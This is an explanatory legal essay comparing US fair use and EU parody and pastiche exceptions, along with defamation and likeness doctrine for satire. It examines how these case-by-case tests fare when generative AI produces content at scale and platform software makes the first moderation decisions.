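# Fair use, parody and satire when machines produce and judge content at scale

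## What a case-by-case exception is and who decides it

Copyright, defamation law and likeness law each allow one person to stop another from publishing something, or to collect damages afterwards. Copyright protects songs, books, films and pictures against copying, defamation law protects reputations against false statements, and likeness law protects a person's face, name and voice against unauthorised use. All three have expressive exceptions, which are legal doctrines that permit speech that would otherwise infringe someone's right. For example, a reviewer may quote the novel under review, and a cartoonist may exaggerate a president's teeth.

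Fair use, the main copyright exception in the United States, is the best known of these doctrines. European Union law has separate copyright exceptions for parody, pastiche and several other purposes. Courts apply most of these exceptions case by case, meaning that a judge decides after looking at what a single work borrows and why. This works as long as disputes are few. Generative AI now lets anyone make songs, pictures and videos of real people in quantities that no court could examine, and software on the large platforms makes most of the first decisions about what stays online. This raises the questions of whether case-by-case exceptions can survive mass production and whether software may apply them.

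### Why the law makes room for borrowing and ridicule

Copyright exists to encourage new work, and new work borrows from old. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over a rap group's version of a Roy Orbison song, by quoting Justice Joseph Story's 1845 observation that every book in literature, science and art must use much that was already known. English judges had allowed "fair abridgements" under the copyright act of 1710, and Story gave the American doctrine of fair use its classic form in 1841. Fair use also protects free speech. *Fair Use by Design* (Elkin-Koren, 2017) describes it as one of the safety valves that let copyright coexist with freedom of expression, since copyright otherwise forbids people to use protected expression without permission. Without it, a playwright could forbid hostile critics to quote the play.

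Exceptions in defamation law are meant to protect public debate. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fake liqueur advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A jury had found that no reasonable reader would take the advertisement for fact, but had still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Court overturned the award, reasoning that public debate needs "breathing space". A public figure who sues over a caricature like this one must therefore prove that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Without this rule, political cartoonists would owe damages for hurting people's feelings, which their work often does.

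Cartoonists also depend on likeness, because a caricature works only when the public recognises its subject. The *Falwell* opinion recalls Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's cigarette holder. If politicians could veto every use of their own faces, they could end the genre. But the justices had held in 1977 that the knowing-or-reckless test does not govern claims over the right of publicity, the right to control how others exploit one's identity. Likeness law therefore needs its own exceptions and cannot simply borrow those of defamation law.

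### Rules, standards and the choice to leave things open

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and a police officer needs only a radar reading to apply it. A standard's content is decided when someone applies it to the facts. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, and the officer who enforces it has to know about the fog, the traffic and the state of the road. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats this timing as the essential difference, and concludes from it that rules take more effort to write and standards more effort to apply. Rules can also forbid safe conduct and allow dangerous conduct, as when the 65-mile limit forbids driving at 70 on an empty, dry motorway but allows driving at 60 in fog.

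Congress chose to keep fair use a standard when it wrote the doctrine into the copyright statute in 1976. It listed four factors for courts to weigh (the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market) and attached no numbers to any of them. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008) reprints the House committee's explanation for this choice beneath the statute. The committee thought the variety of situations was endless and exact rules were impossible. It did not want to "freeze the doctrine" while technology was changing so quickly, and the main concern at the time was the photocopier.

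Authors Alliance's *Fair Use Week* recounts how copyright specialists responded to a study of fair use made before Congress legislated on it. All of them praised the study and recommended that Congress do nothing. Some feared that a statute would stop the doctrine from growing. Many said that if Congress had to legislate, it should write down the judges' existing practice in as little detail as possible, which is roughly what Congress did.

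Teachers wanted more certainty than that, and they got some numbers, though not in the statute itself. In March 1976, representatives of schools, authors and publishers agreed on guidelines, which the House committee printed in its report. A teacher could copy for a class a complete poem of less than 250 words, if it ran to no more than two pages, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. These are rules, but the parties described them as a minimum, so a teacher who hands out a poem of 300 words does not infringe merely by exceeding the word limit. Whether that copying is fair use has to be judged case by case. Organisations of university professors and law schools still objected that the guidelines were too restrictive.

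EU law names particular purposes instead of offering one general test of fairness, but those purposes can be as open to interpretation as the word "fair". The copyright directive of 2001 permitted "pastiche" without defining it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined it only in April 2026, in *Pelham II*. As the case-law site IPPT (2026) summarises the ruling, a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognise as one.

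Open-ended wording can help or hurt speakers, depending on whether it appears in an exception or a prohibition. An open-ended exception lets a judge excuse a joke that no legislator foresaw, though speakers cannot know beforehand how a court will rule. Falwell's lawyers wanted an open-ended prohibition, arguing that a publisher should pay for ridicule that is "outrageous". The justices refused because jurors would apply that word according to their own tastes and could punish jokes they disliked.

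### Parody and satire

In everyday English, "parody" and "satire" are almost interchangeable. Luther Campbell, whose group 2 Live Crew recorded the song in the 1994 case, said in an affidavit that he had meant to "satirize the original work", which copyright law calls parody.

A parody mocks or comments on the work or person it borrows from. Satire uses ridicule to comment on the world, and may borrow from something that is not its target. The difference affects whether the borrowing was necessary. A songwriter who mocks a particular song has to let the audience recognize it, but one who mocks the government could write a new tune. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore says satire "requires justification for the very act of borrowing". If a songwriter takes a famous melody only to get attention or to avoid the work of composing one, the claim to fair use is weaker.

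The justices said in a footnote that satire may still be fair use with a weaker justification when there is little risk that people will substitute the new work for the original. They also refused to presume that parodies are fair, partly because parody and satire often overlap. For example, a songwriter may mock a sentimental ballad and, through it, the society that loved the ballad.

The target can also depend on who is complaining. Hustler's page copied the layout of a real Campari advertising series in which celebrities talked about their "first time". For Falwell, the page was a parody because it mocked him. Campari could have argued more strongly that the magazine merely used its advertisements to mock someone else, although the page also made fun of the campaign's innuendo. A program that sorts uploads into "parody" and "not parody" would need information about who is complaining.

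### A defence or a right

One view of fair use is that the user has infringed but has a good excuse, which a court will hear if somebody sues. The other is that the user never infringed and was entitled to publish from the start. The two views may lead to the same judgment in court, but the difference matters a good deal to everyone who acts before a court does.

American law has elements of both. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court called fair use an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, and the case went back to the lower courts partly because 2 Live Crew had offered no evidence about the market for rap versions of Orbison's song. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that fair use is "wholly authorized by the law", so a rightsholder must consider it before telling a platform that an upload is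 unlawful. The court still left the burden of proving fair use with the user.

ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, attacked that reading. It cited an earlier decision on a Dr. Seuss parody, in which the same appeals court treated fair use as an affirmative defence and faulted the defendants for bringing no market evidence. The objection shows that the court's language had shifted, but it is less damaging to the result, because the Dr. Seuss ruling concerned who must produce evidence once a lawsuit is under way. *Lenz* did not change that. It added a duty that applies earlier, when there is no lawsuit and usually never will be. Elkin-Koren considers this early stage the one that matters. Automated enforcement keeps disputes away from judges, so a defence that people can raise only in court is of little use to them. She therefore argues for treating fair use as a user's right.

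European law has gone further in that direction. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU upheld Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large upload platforms responsible for keeping unlicensed works off their services. The judges relied partly on the directive's safeguards for users, which include a requirement that member states ensure people may upload their own content for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche. The judges called the exceptions "user rights", but *What does the CJEU judgment in C-401/19 mean for the national transpositions* (2022), a post on the law blog IPKat, notes that what exceptions give users is still debated.

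### Who decides, and when

A judge is only the last of several possible deciders, and most uploads never get that far.

- The speaker decides first, before posting anything, and generally without a lawyer. Someone who is unsure may drop a lawful joke, and nobody will ever know about it.
- The platform's software acts at the moment of upload or soon afterwards. On YouTube a matching system called Content ID compares new videos with works that rightsholders have registered, and each rightsholder can choose to block a match or earn money from it.
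- The rightsholder, or the person whose face or reputation is at stake, can complain once the material is online. Large copyright owners often leave this to agencies that find copies and send notices automatically.
- A human reviewer comes in after the uploader objects. The 2019 directive calls for human review of such complaints at the platform, and for an impartial body outside the courts if the dispute continues.
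- A court acts only if somebody sues, and then months or years later.

The *Lenz* case involved nearly all of them. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant in Universal's legal department, who searched YouTube for Prince songs every day, judged that the song was the focus of the video and added the video to a list of more than 200 for removal. His guidelines did not mention fair use. YouTube took the video down in June. Lenz sent a counter-notice, a formal request from an uploader to restore material, but Universal objected to its wording. She then found a lawyer willing to work for free and sent a second counter-notice, which succeeded in mid-July. After that, she sued. In September 2015 the appeals court left for trial the question of whether Universal had honestly believed the video was unlawful.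 Whether the video stayed online had been settled eight years earlier, through the assistant's decision, the two counter-notices and YouTube's response to them.

Deciders at every stage can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful removal takes down content that the law protects. In a likely example from Elkin-Koren, players of *Grand Theft Auto V* replaced the game's sticky bombs with exploding Samsung phones, based on a model notorious for catching fire, and Samsung sent copyright notices. A missed violation leaves unlawful content online. On 3 December 2026, a 23-second audio clip appeared on X in which a voice like Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass's made harmful remarks about immigrants. Bass denounced it as a fake the next day, according to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026), a report by the local news site MyNewsLA. If she is right and the clip is defamatory,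 every platform that keeps it up is missing a violation. But a platform that removed every imitation of a mayor's voice would also remove impressionists' work.

### Three test examples

Three invented cases make it possible to compare legal tests and technical systems on the same material.

- The mocking song: a user has an AI system sing mocking new words to the melody of a famous song. The user posts the recording without asking the songwriter.
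- The villain mayor: a photorealistic AI video shows a serving mayor as a comic-book villain. The face is convincing and the events are plainly impossible.
- The captioned nude: an AI-generated picture shows a politician naked, though the politician never posed for it. The person who posts it adds the caption "satire".

The song clearly resembles 2 Live Crew's, which took musicians and a record company to produce. The mayor example has closer precedents in AI-made campaign videos. Cole (2026) describes one in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, which puts Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul into what looks like a prescription drug commercial. In Los Angeles, the mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt built much of his campaign on such videos and lost. Scher (2026) concluded in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop* that this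 material may win views but not votes.

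## How courts decide fair use, parody and pastiche in copyright

An American judge who had to rule on the mocking song would begin with section 107 of the Copyright Act, which lists the four factors of fair use:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. what kind of work the original is, such as a creative or a factual one;
3. how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was;
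4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Congress gave the four fair use factors no weights, so a judge cannot just count how many favor each side. The judge must weigh them together in light of the purpose of copyright, and the 2 Live Crew case shows how a court does this for a parody.

### The four factors in *Campbell*

Roy Orbison and William Dees wrote "Oh, Pretty Woman" in 1964. In July 1989, 2 Live Crew's manager told the publisher, Acuff-Rose, that the group had written a parody, and offered to credit the songwriters and pay a fee. Acuff-Rose refused. The group released its version anyway, and had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reprints the Supreme Court's opinion with the lyrics of both songs. Orbison's narrator admires a woman on the street,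 begs her to stop, and is about to go home alone when she walks back to him. 2 Live Crew kept the first line, then sang about a "big hairy woman", a bald-headed woman and an unfaithful woman, and the singer is relieved to learn that the unfaithful woman's baby is not his.

A trial judge in Tennessee found this fair. The federal appeals court reversed, using two shortcuts. It presumed that commercial copying is unfair, relying on a sentence in *Sony*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about home video recording. It also held that the group had taken too much by copying the "heart" of the song. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both shortcuts and worked through the factors one at a time.

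Under the first factor, a judge asks whether the new work merely replaces the original or is "transformative", meaning that it adds something with a further purpose or a different character. For a claimed parody, the justices asked only whether a parodic character "may reasonably be perceived". They thought it could, because listeners could take the taunts and the demand for sex as a comment on how naive Orbison's romantic fantasy was. They did not ask whether the parody was any good (they "might not assign a high rank" to it), and they said a parodist does not have to label the work as a parody.

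The group's profits counted against it, but only as one factor. People generally do news reporting, criticism and teaching for money, so a presumption against commercial use would exclude most of the examples of fair use that Congress listed in the statute. A parody used in an advertisement deserves less leniency than one sold for its own sake, and one that students perform once at school deserves the most. The more transformative a work is, the less its commercial character matters.

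The second factor hardly affected the result. Orbison's song is creative, and copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. But parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works, so this factor rarely helps separate fair parodies from unfair ones.

The third factor, how much the group copied, was harder. In 1985 the Supreme Court had ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words were the heart of the book. 2 Live Crew copied the opening bass riff and first line of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which are arguably its heart. But a parodist has to remind the audience of the original, and the most memorable part does that best, so the justices looked at what else the group had done. The lyrics departed sharply from Orbison's after the first line, so the group had not taken too many words.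 In the music, the group added scraper noises, solos in different keys and a new drum beat, but it also repeated the riff throughout, and the Court left the lower courts to decide whether that was excessive.

The fourth factor counts only the harm from people buying the new work in place of the original or of a version the owner might license. Copyright gives no remedy when a parody, like a scathing theatre review, destroys demand for the original by criticizing it. Acuff-Rose also could not claim a lost market for parodies, since songwriters rarely license ridicule of their own songs. But it could license an ordinary rap version, and 2 Live Crew's parody was also a rap song. The group therefore needed evidence about the rap market to win without a trial, and it had none.

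The factors depend on one another. The parodic purpose that the justices found under the first factor determined how much copying they would tolerate under the third. The amount of copying also affected the fourth, because a work that borrows a lot and adds little is more likely to replace the original. A judge who scored each factor separately and added up the scores would miss these connections. The justices also noted that a court need not always ban a parody that goes too far, since damages may compensate the owner while the public keeps access to the work.

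Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but worried about how easily musicians could exploit it. He argued that almost any modern version of an old song can be explained afterwards as a comment on the original's naivety, and that just the thought of a rap version of Beethoven's Fifth makes people smile. He went further than the other justices in wanting courts to resolve doubts against the self-proclaimed parodist and to protect only works that target the original composition.

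### What *Warhol* changed

*Campbell* described a transformative work as one that alters the original with "new expression, meaning, or message". In *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected reading that phrase on its own, which could have excused almost any adaptation by a talented artist.

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the photograph once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made the illustration and 15 further works from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, an orange silkscreen, to the publisher Condé Nast for the cover of a commemorative magazine. Condé Nast paid the foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing. In the lawsuit that followed, the foundation argued that Warhol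 had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into a larger-than-life icon.

Seven of the nine justices held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith anyway. They examined only the use in dispute, the 2016 licence, and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's silkscreen were both portraits of Prince that magazines paid to license for stories about him. When two works share a purpose and the later use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the copier unless the copying has another justification. The argument for fair use might be stronger if the same silkscreen appeared in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol.

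The majority held that new meaning was not enough, mainly because copyright owners also control derivative works, such as films, sequels and musical arrangements, and most of these add new meaning. A commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain" would sound different from the original, but the remixer would still need a licence. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had undervalued what Warhol added. She argued that a magazine editor choosing between the two portraits would see that they differed in look and message. The majority answered that an editor might also prefer an unauthorised sequel over the original short story, but that this would not make the sequel fair use.

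Targeting the original matters because it justifies the copying. Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans copy a protected label, but they comment on consumer culture partly through that label, and an invented brand would not have worked as well. The foundation, however, could have made its point about celebrity with any photograph of Prince, including one it had paid for. Kennedy gave a second reason in *Campbell*. Owners who dislike criticism will refuse to license it, so without an exception the public might never see it. But photographers routinely license portraits to artists, as Goldsmith showed with undisputed evidence.

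Commentators disagree about how much the decision unsettled fair use. *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that the majority had reinterpreted a framework stable for nearly 30 years, and predicted a decade or more of renewed disputes over the doctrine. EFF, a digital rights group, stressed that the majority had expressly reaffirmed *Campbell*. EFF's reading is more convincing for parodists, because the majority used parody as its model of justified copying. The risk has grown for people who borrow a work to comment on another subject, or simply to make something new and beautiful.

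### Parody in the European Union

The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states permit use "for the purpose of caricature, parody or pastiche". EU judges first ask whether a work fits one of those categories, and they do not apply the four fair use factors.

The test for parody comes from the CJEU's *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014). At Ghent's New Year reception in January 2011, Johan Deckmyn of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang handed out calendars. Their cover imitated that of a 1961 *Suske en Wiske* comic book, which shows a character in a white tunic throwing coins to people scrambling to pick them up. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent wore the tunic, and the people collecting the coins wore veils or were people of colour. The cartoonist's heirs sued, arguing that a parody must be critical, original and humorous, must ridicule the work it borrows from, and must take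 no more than strictly necessary.

The CJEU required much less. A parody has two essential characteristics: it evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it expresses humour or mockery. It need not show any further originality, name its source or be about the original. Deckmyn's calendar used the comic book only to mock the mayor. American courts would call that satire and ask why he needed this particular drawing, but in the EU it can qualify as parody.

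If a work passes this test, the national court must then consider all the circumstances and decide whether applying the exception would strike a fair balance between the copyright owner's interests and the user's freedom of expression. The CJEU said that if the drawing conveyed a racially discriminatory message, the heirs had "in principle, a legitimate interest" in keeping their comic book from being associated with it. It left the Belgian court to decide whether the message was discriminatory and, if so, how much that mattered. An American court applying *Campbell* would not have weighed the heirs' embarrassment, because American copyright law protects the market for a work and does not consider whether a parody is in bad taste.

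The European Copyright Society's *Opinion on the Judgment of the CJEU in Case C-201/13 Deckmyn* (2014) welcomed the judgment because the judges had moved away from reading exceptions strictly where freedom of expression is at stake. That is true of the definition of parody, but the balancing step makes the exception less certain. A cartoonist can tell whether a drawing is funny and different from its source, but will find it much harder to predict how a court will weigh "all the circumstances".

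### Pastiche after *Pelham II*

The pastiche case concerns a two-second rhythm sequence that the producer Moses Pelham and a co-composer took from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall". In 1997 they looped it under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. According to IPPT, Kraftwerk's founders complained that Pelham could have recorded the sequence himself. In 2019, in an earlier round of the litigation, the CJEU held that a record producer can object to even a very short sample unless the sampler has altered it so much that it is unrecognisable to the ear. Germany then introduced an exception for pastiche in June 2021, and its Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU what "pastiche" meant.

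The question mattered because a Hamburg court had found that "Nur mir" neither imitated the style of the Kraftwerk sequence nor made fun of it, though the song engaged with the sequence artistically by moving it into another genre while keeping it recognisable. Pelham would therefore lose if pastiche required humour or stylistic imitation. He would win if it covered every artistic reuse, but a definition that broad would also protect nearly everyone else who borrowed from existing work.

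The Grand Chamber, the formation of 15 judges that hears the CJEU's most important cases, chose a position between these on 14 April 2026. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026) gives the exact wording, which breaks down into these elements:

- The new work evokes one or more existing works.
- It is noticeably different from them.
- It uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects, and sampling is one way of doing so. Someone who borrows only unprotected elements needs no exception.
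- It uses those elements to engage with the existing works in an artistic or creative dialogue. This may be an open imitation of their style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, but these are only examples.
- The dialogue is recognisable as such.

The last element excludes people who hide their borrowing. According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), pastiche does not cover concealed imitations or plagiarism. Yet under the 2019 ruling, a musician who distorts a sample until listeners cannot recognise it does not infringe the record producer's right. A musician who uses a sample openly and responds to it may have made a pastiche. The musician most at risk is the one who leaves the sample recognisable but does not respond to the original.

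A work passes the recognition test if a person who knows the original could recognise it as a pastiche, whatever the musician intended. The German court had also asked about such a person's "intellectual understanding", and Rosati (2026), in *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, sees this informed observer as a new fictional character for copyright law, comparable to the average consumer of trade mark law. The test resembles the American one, which asks whether a parody can reasonably be perceived, but the European observer must know the source, so a listener who has never heard Kraftwerk could not judge whether "Nur mir" is a pastiche of it.

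Critics have raised two objections. *All you need is dialogue*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, argues that the ruling may have made the parody exception redundant. If pastiche includes humorous engagement with an existing work, every parody seems to be a pastiche. The judges had insisted that the terms overlap but remain distinct, and *Deckmyn* suggests one reason, which is that a pastiche must engage with the work it borrows from, whereas a parody may use that work to mock somebody else. Deckmyn's calendar contained little or no comment on *Suske en Wiske*, so it might be a parody without being a pastiche. The objection is stronger for parodies that do target their source, since these now seem to qualify under both exceptions.

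The other objection is that the judges left the word "dialogue" vague. AIPPI's *Pelham II*, from an association of intellectual property lawyers, notes that they did not say how far a creative transformation must go to count as one. The Wolters Kluwer post makes the same complaint and says little is likely to change for most musicians. Distributors usually require them to confirm that they hold the necessary rights, so a sampler with a good legal argument may get a cheaper licence but still need one. Rosati adds that the judges did not expressly discuss the three-step test, a general limit on exceptions that bars them from conflicting with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harming its owner. The test is EU law's closest equivalent to the fourth American factor, and its role in pastiche cases remains unclear.

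This objection seems right to me only for now. National courts will define "dialogue" more fully as they decide cases, as American courts did with "transformative", though the meaning of that word was still contested three decades later in *Warhol*.

### How predictable the outcomes are

Lawyers long regarded fair use as unusually unpredictable, and its leading cases support that view. In both *Campbell* and *Warhol*, a trial judge found fair use and an appeals court reversed. The Supreme Court then overturned the appeals court in *Campbell* but upheld it in *Warhol*, where two justices dissented.

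Leading cases may be unrepresentative, however, so *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) covered every reported federal opinion that made substantial use of the four-factor test, 306 opinions from 215 cases. It recorded each court's findings on each factor and the outcome of the case. Beebe later extended the data through 2019, to 579 opinions from 435 cases. Appeals courts reversed the trial court in 31.3% of their majority fair use opinions, and 11.3% of those opinions drew a dissent. Both rates are normal for federal civil cases. Defendants won on fair use in 38.2% of the cases, counting only the last opinion in each.

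Two of the factors track the result closely. In 169 of the opinions that reached a definite result and survived any appeal, courts found that the fourth factor, market effect, weighed against fair use, and they rejected the defence in all but three of these. In 78 opinions after *Campbell*, courts found the use transformative, and in 75 of those they also found it fair. Courts found a parody in 26 cases and ruled it fair in 23 of them, and the last loss was in 1988.

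These figures show that judges are consistent, but they are less useful to someone deciding whether to post a song. The same judge decides whether a work is transformative and whether it is fair, and may decide the first question with the second in mind. Beebe found, however, that judges often admit that a factor points against their overall result, which suggests that they do not adjust every finding to fit that result. Even so, the parody figures cover only works that a court has already accepted as parodies, and the parties often disagree about whether a work is a parody at all.

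Pamela Samuelson, in *Unbundling Fair Uses* (2009), argued that fair use cases fall into recurring patterns when sorted by the kind of use and the policy behind it, and look incoherent only when read as a single group. Sorting them this way lets a lawyer compare a new parody with earlier parodies instead of with photocopying. Matthew Sag, in *Predicting Fair Use* (2012), tested whether facts the parties would know before trial predict outcomes, and found outcomes more consistent than the doctrine's reputation suggested. Sag also found that defendants do better when the copyright owner is an individual rather than a company, and Beebe's later data support this. Beebe found no link between judges' political leanings and their fair use rulings.

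This evidence is limited because it all predates *Warhol* and comes from disputes that ended in a published opinion, which are not a random sample of borrowing. Lower courts have also been slow to follow the Supreme Court. Beebe counted 37 opinions after *Campbell* that still cited the old presumption against commercial use without acknowledging that the justices had corrected it.

Courts also issue very few decisions. Beebe's data contain about 14 opinions a year on average, from about ten cases. The number has risen recently. Lerner, Hartman and Wilcher, who counted more inclusively, found 72 federal opinions between January 2019 and late February 2021, or about 33 a year. Many recent opinions concern copied photographs, including 18 of the 25 trial court opinions in Beebe's data for 2018. There were roughly two parody cases every three years. In the EU, the CJEU has defined parody once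 and pastiche once, 12 years apart.

### The mocking song under both systems

The user in the example put mocking new words to a famous melody. The outcome depends heavily on what the words mock, as the table shows. The table does not cover whether it matters that a machine performed the song, or any claim over an imitation of the original singer's voice.

| What the new words do | US fair use | EU parody | EU pastiche |
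|---|---|---|---|
| Mock the famous song itself | Probably fair, if the user took a reasonable amount | Qualifies, subject to fair balance | Probably qualifies |
| Mock the city's mayor | Doubtful, especially if the song earns money | Qualifies, subject to fair balance | Doubtful, unless the words also respond to the song |
| Pay the song an affectionate tribute without joking | Weak | Does not qualify | May qualify |

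If the words mock the song, the first factor favours the user in the United States, and the second will hardly matter. The user's case is weakest on the third factor, the amount taken, because the user copied the entire melody. 2 Live Crew borrowed only a riff and one line, and the Supreme Court still did not decide whether repeating the riff was acceptable. A 30-second verse would therefore be safer than a full-length version. Justice Kennedy also wanted to deny protection to people who "add a few silly words to someone else's song". Under the fourth factor, few people would play the mocking version instead of the original, but a polished recording might compete with comic or new-genre versions that the songwriter licenses.

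If the words mock the mayor, the user has to explain why they needed this melody. "Everyone knows it" is a poor answer, because it just means that the melody attracts attention. The user's best argument is that a free clip with a small audience doesn't replace anything the songwriter sells, since the Court has accepted that satire needs less justification when it is unlikely to substitute for the original.

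An EU judge would find parody more easily in both versions, because the melody evokes the original, the new words make a noticeable difference, and the mockery may be aimed at anyone. The fair balance is the harder question. If the verses about the mayor contained racist abuse, the songwriter could argue, as the *Suske en Wiske* heirs did, that the song should not be associated with the abuse. An American judge would give that argument no weight under the four factors and would still ask why the user needed the tune.

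## How courts decide parody and satire of real people

The mayor in the second version of the mocking song could not sue for copyright infringement, because the mayor did not write the song and copyright does not cover a reputation or a face. The mayor would have to sue for defamation or under likeness law. Judges decide defamation claims over satire by asking what a reasonable audience would believe. In likeness cases, California judges ask how much the artist added to the likeness. Both tests developed around printed jokes and drawings, and photorealistic video makes them harder to apply.

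### What a reasonable reader would believe

Defamation requires a statement of fact, and an obvious joke does not make one, so satirists need no special defence. *Kamala Harris, Satire, and Where the Wild Things Are*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that whether a statement is unlawful depends partly on how a reasonable person would understand it. Courts reason the same way about people accused of making threats or impersonating someone. If a reasonable person would see the joke, the claimant has failed to prove part of the case, whereas someone who relies on fair use must prove it themselves.

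The jury in *Hustler v. Falwell* applied this test when it rejected the preacher's libel claim. The liqueur advertisement carried a small-print notice at the foot of the page not to take it seriously, the table of contents listed it as fiction, and no preacher would tell such a story about himself to sell a drink. The jury still awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned the award, which stopped public figures from avoiding the factual test by suing for emotional distress instead of libel.

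Readers had less help recognizing the satire in *New Times v. Isaacks*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2004. The authorities had arrested a 13-year-old boy and detained him for five days over a Halloween story about shooting a teacher and two classmates. He had written it for a school assignment and received a grade of 100. The *Dallas Observer*, a weekly newspaper, responded with an invented report in which the judge and prosecutor from his case pursued a six-year-old girl for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the article, officials shackled the girl's ankles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included spraying a boy with pineapple juice, and a religious group with the initials GOOF wanted publishers to review children's books. The real judge and prosecutor sued for libel.

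A trial judge and three appeals judges let the case go ahead. The appeals judges noted that the newspaper had run the article as its lead story under the heading "News", with a photograph of the child and no disclaimer. The article quoted the officials one would expect to comment and mixed the invented arrest with references to the real one. The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The justices wrote that the reasonable reader "is no dullard" and considers an article as a whole before deciding what it asserts. They gave more weight to the absurdity of the article's contents than to its format, which the lower courts had mainly relied on.

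The justices also held that it does not matter whether some actual readers believed the story. A hundred complaints from people who believed a satirical article would therefore not prove it defamatory. Some readers always believe satire, and a Michigan sheriff's department once issued an urgent warning about telemarketing by al-Qaida, which *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, had invented. The justices wanted to protect dry irony as well as slapstick, because a test that favoured unmistakable jokes would reward the crudest humour.

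Applied literally, the knowing-or-reckless test for public figures would not protect satirists, because they always know their stories are made up. The Texas court therefore asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the article as stating actual facts. Under this version, a satirist who misjudges the audience in good faith has a defence.

### When the likeness itself is the complaint

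A likeness claim does not require deception. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court considered a charcoal drawing of the comedy act the Three Stooges, which an artist had sold as lithographs and on T-shirts. The drawing deceived nobody, but the company that owned the performers' publicity rights sued because the artist had profited from their faces without a licence.

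The court borrowed the word "transformative" from fair use. It asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of it. In close cases, a judge may also ask whether the work's commercial value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. The artist lost because he had drawn the performers skilfully but literally. The court said a caricature or parody could pass the test, and it thought Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might pass too.

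In two later cases, California courts applied the test to a fantastical portrayal and a realistic one. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter objected to a comic book that turned them into half-human, half-worm villains. The publisher won easily because the artists had used the brothers' appearance as material for new characters. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a game company had made realistic animated copies of a rock band's members. Players could make the copies perform in outer space, but an appeals court let the band's claim proceed because they were exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. The judges accepted that context can transform even a literal likeness, but thought the context in this game did not.

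An AI video that copies someone's face perfectly is therefore harder to defend under this test, because the face itself shows no artistic alteration. The video's maker has to point to what the person does in it instead. But politicians have weaker likeness claims than musicians. California's statute on the likenesses of living people exempts uses connected with news, public affairs or a political campaign. Congress has considered the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over digital replicas, with its own exceptions.

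### What photorealism takes away

With older forms of ridicule, audiences could recognise the imitation before they considered whether its content was believable. A cartoonist drew the nose too long, and an impressionist sounded not quite like the president. A good AI video removes these cues. It also adds something like the photograph in the *Dallas Observer*, which the lower court had treated as a sign of authenticity. Viewers must then rely on the person's words and actions, the caption and who posted the video.

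The best-known test of these remaining cues is a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as Mr Reagan, released in July 2024. It resembled a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate, and used a synthetic version of her voice to describe her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and a puppet of the deep state. Kohls called it a parody in the title. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied on X that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

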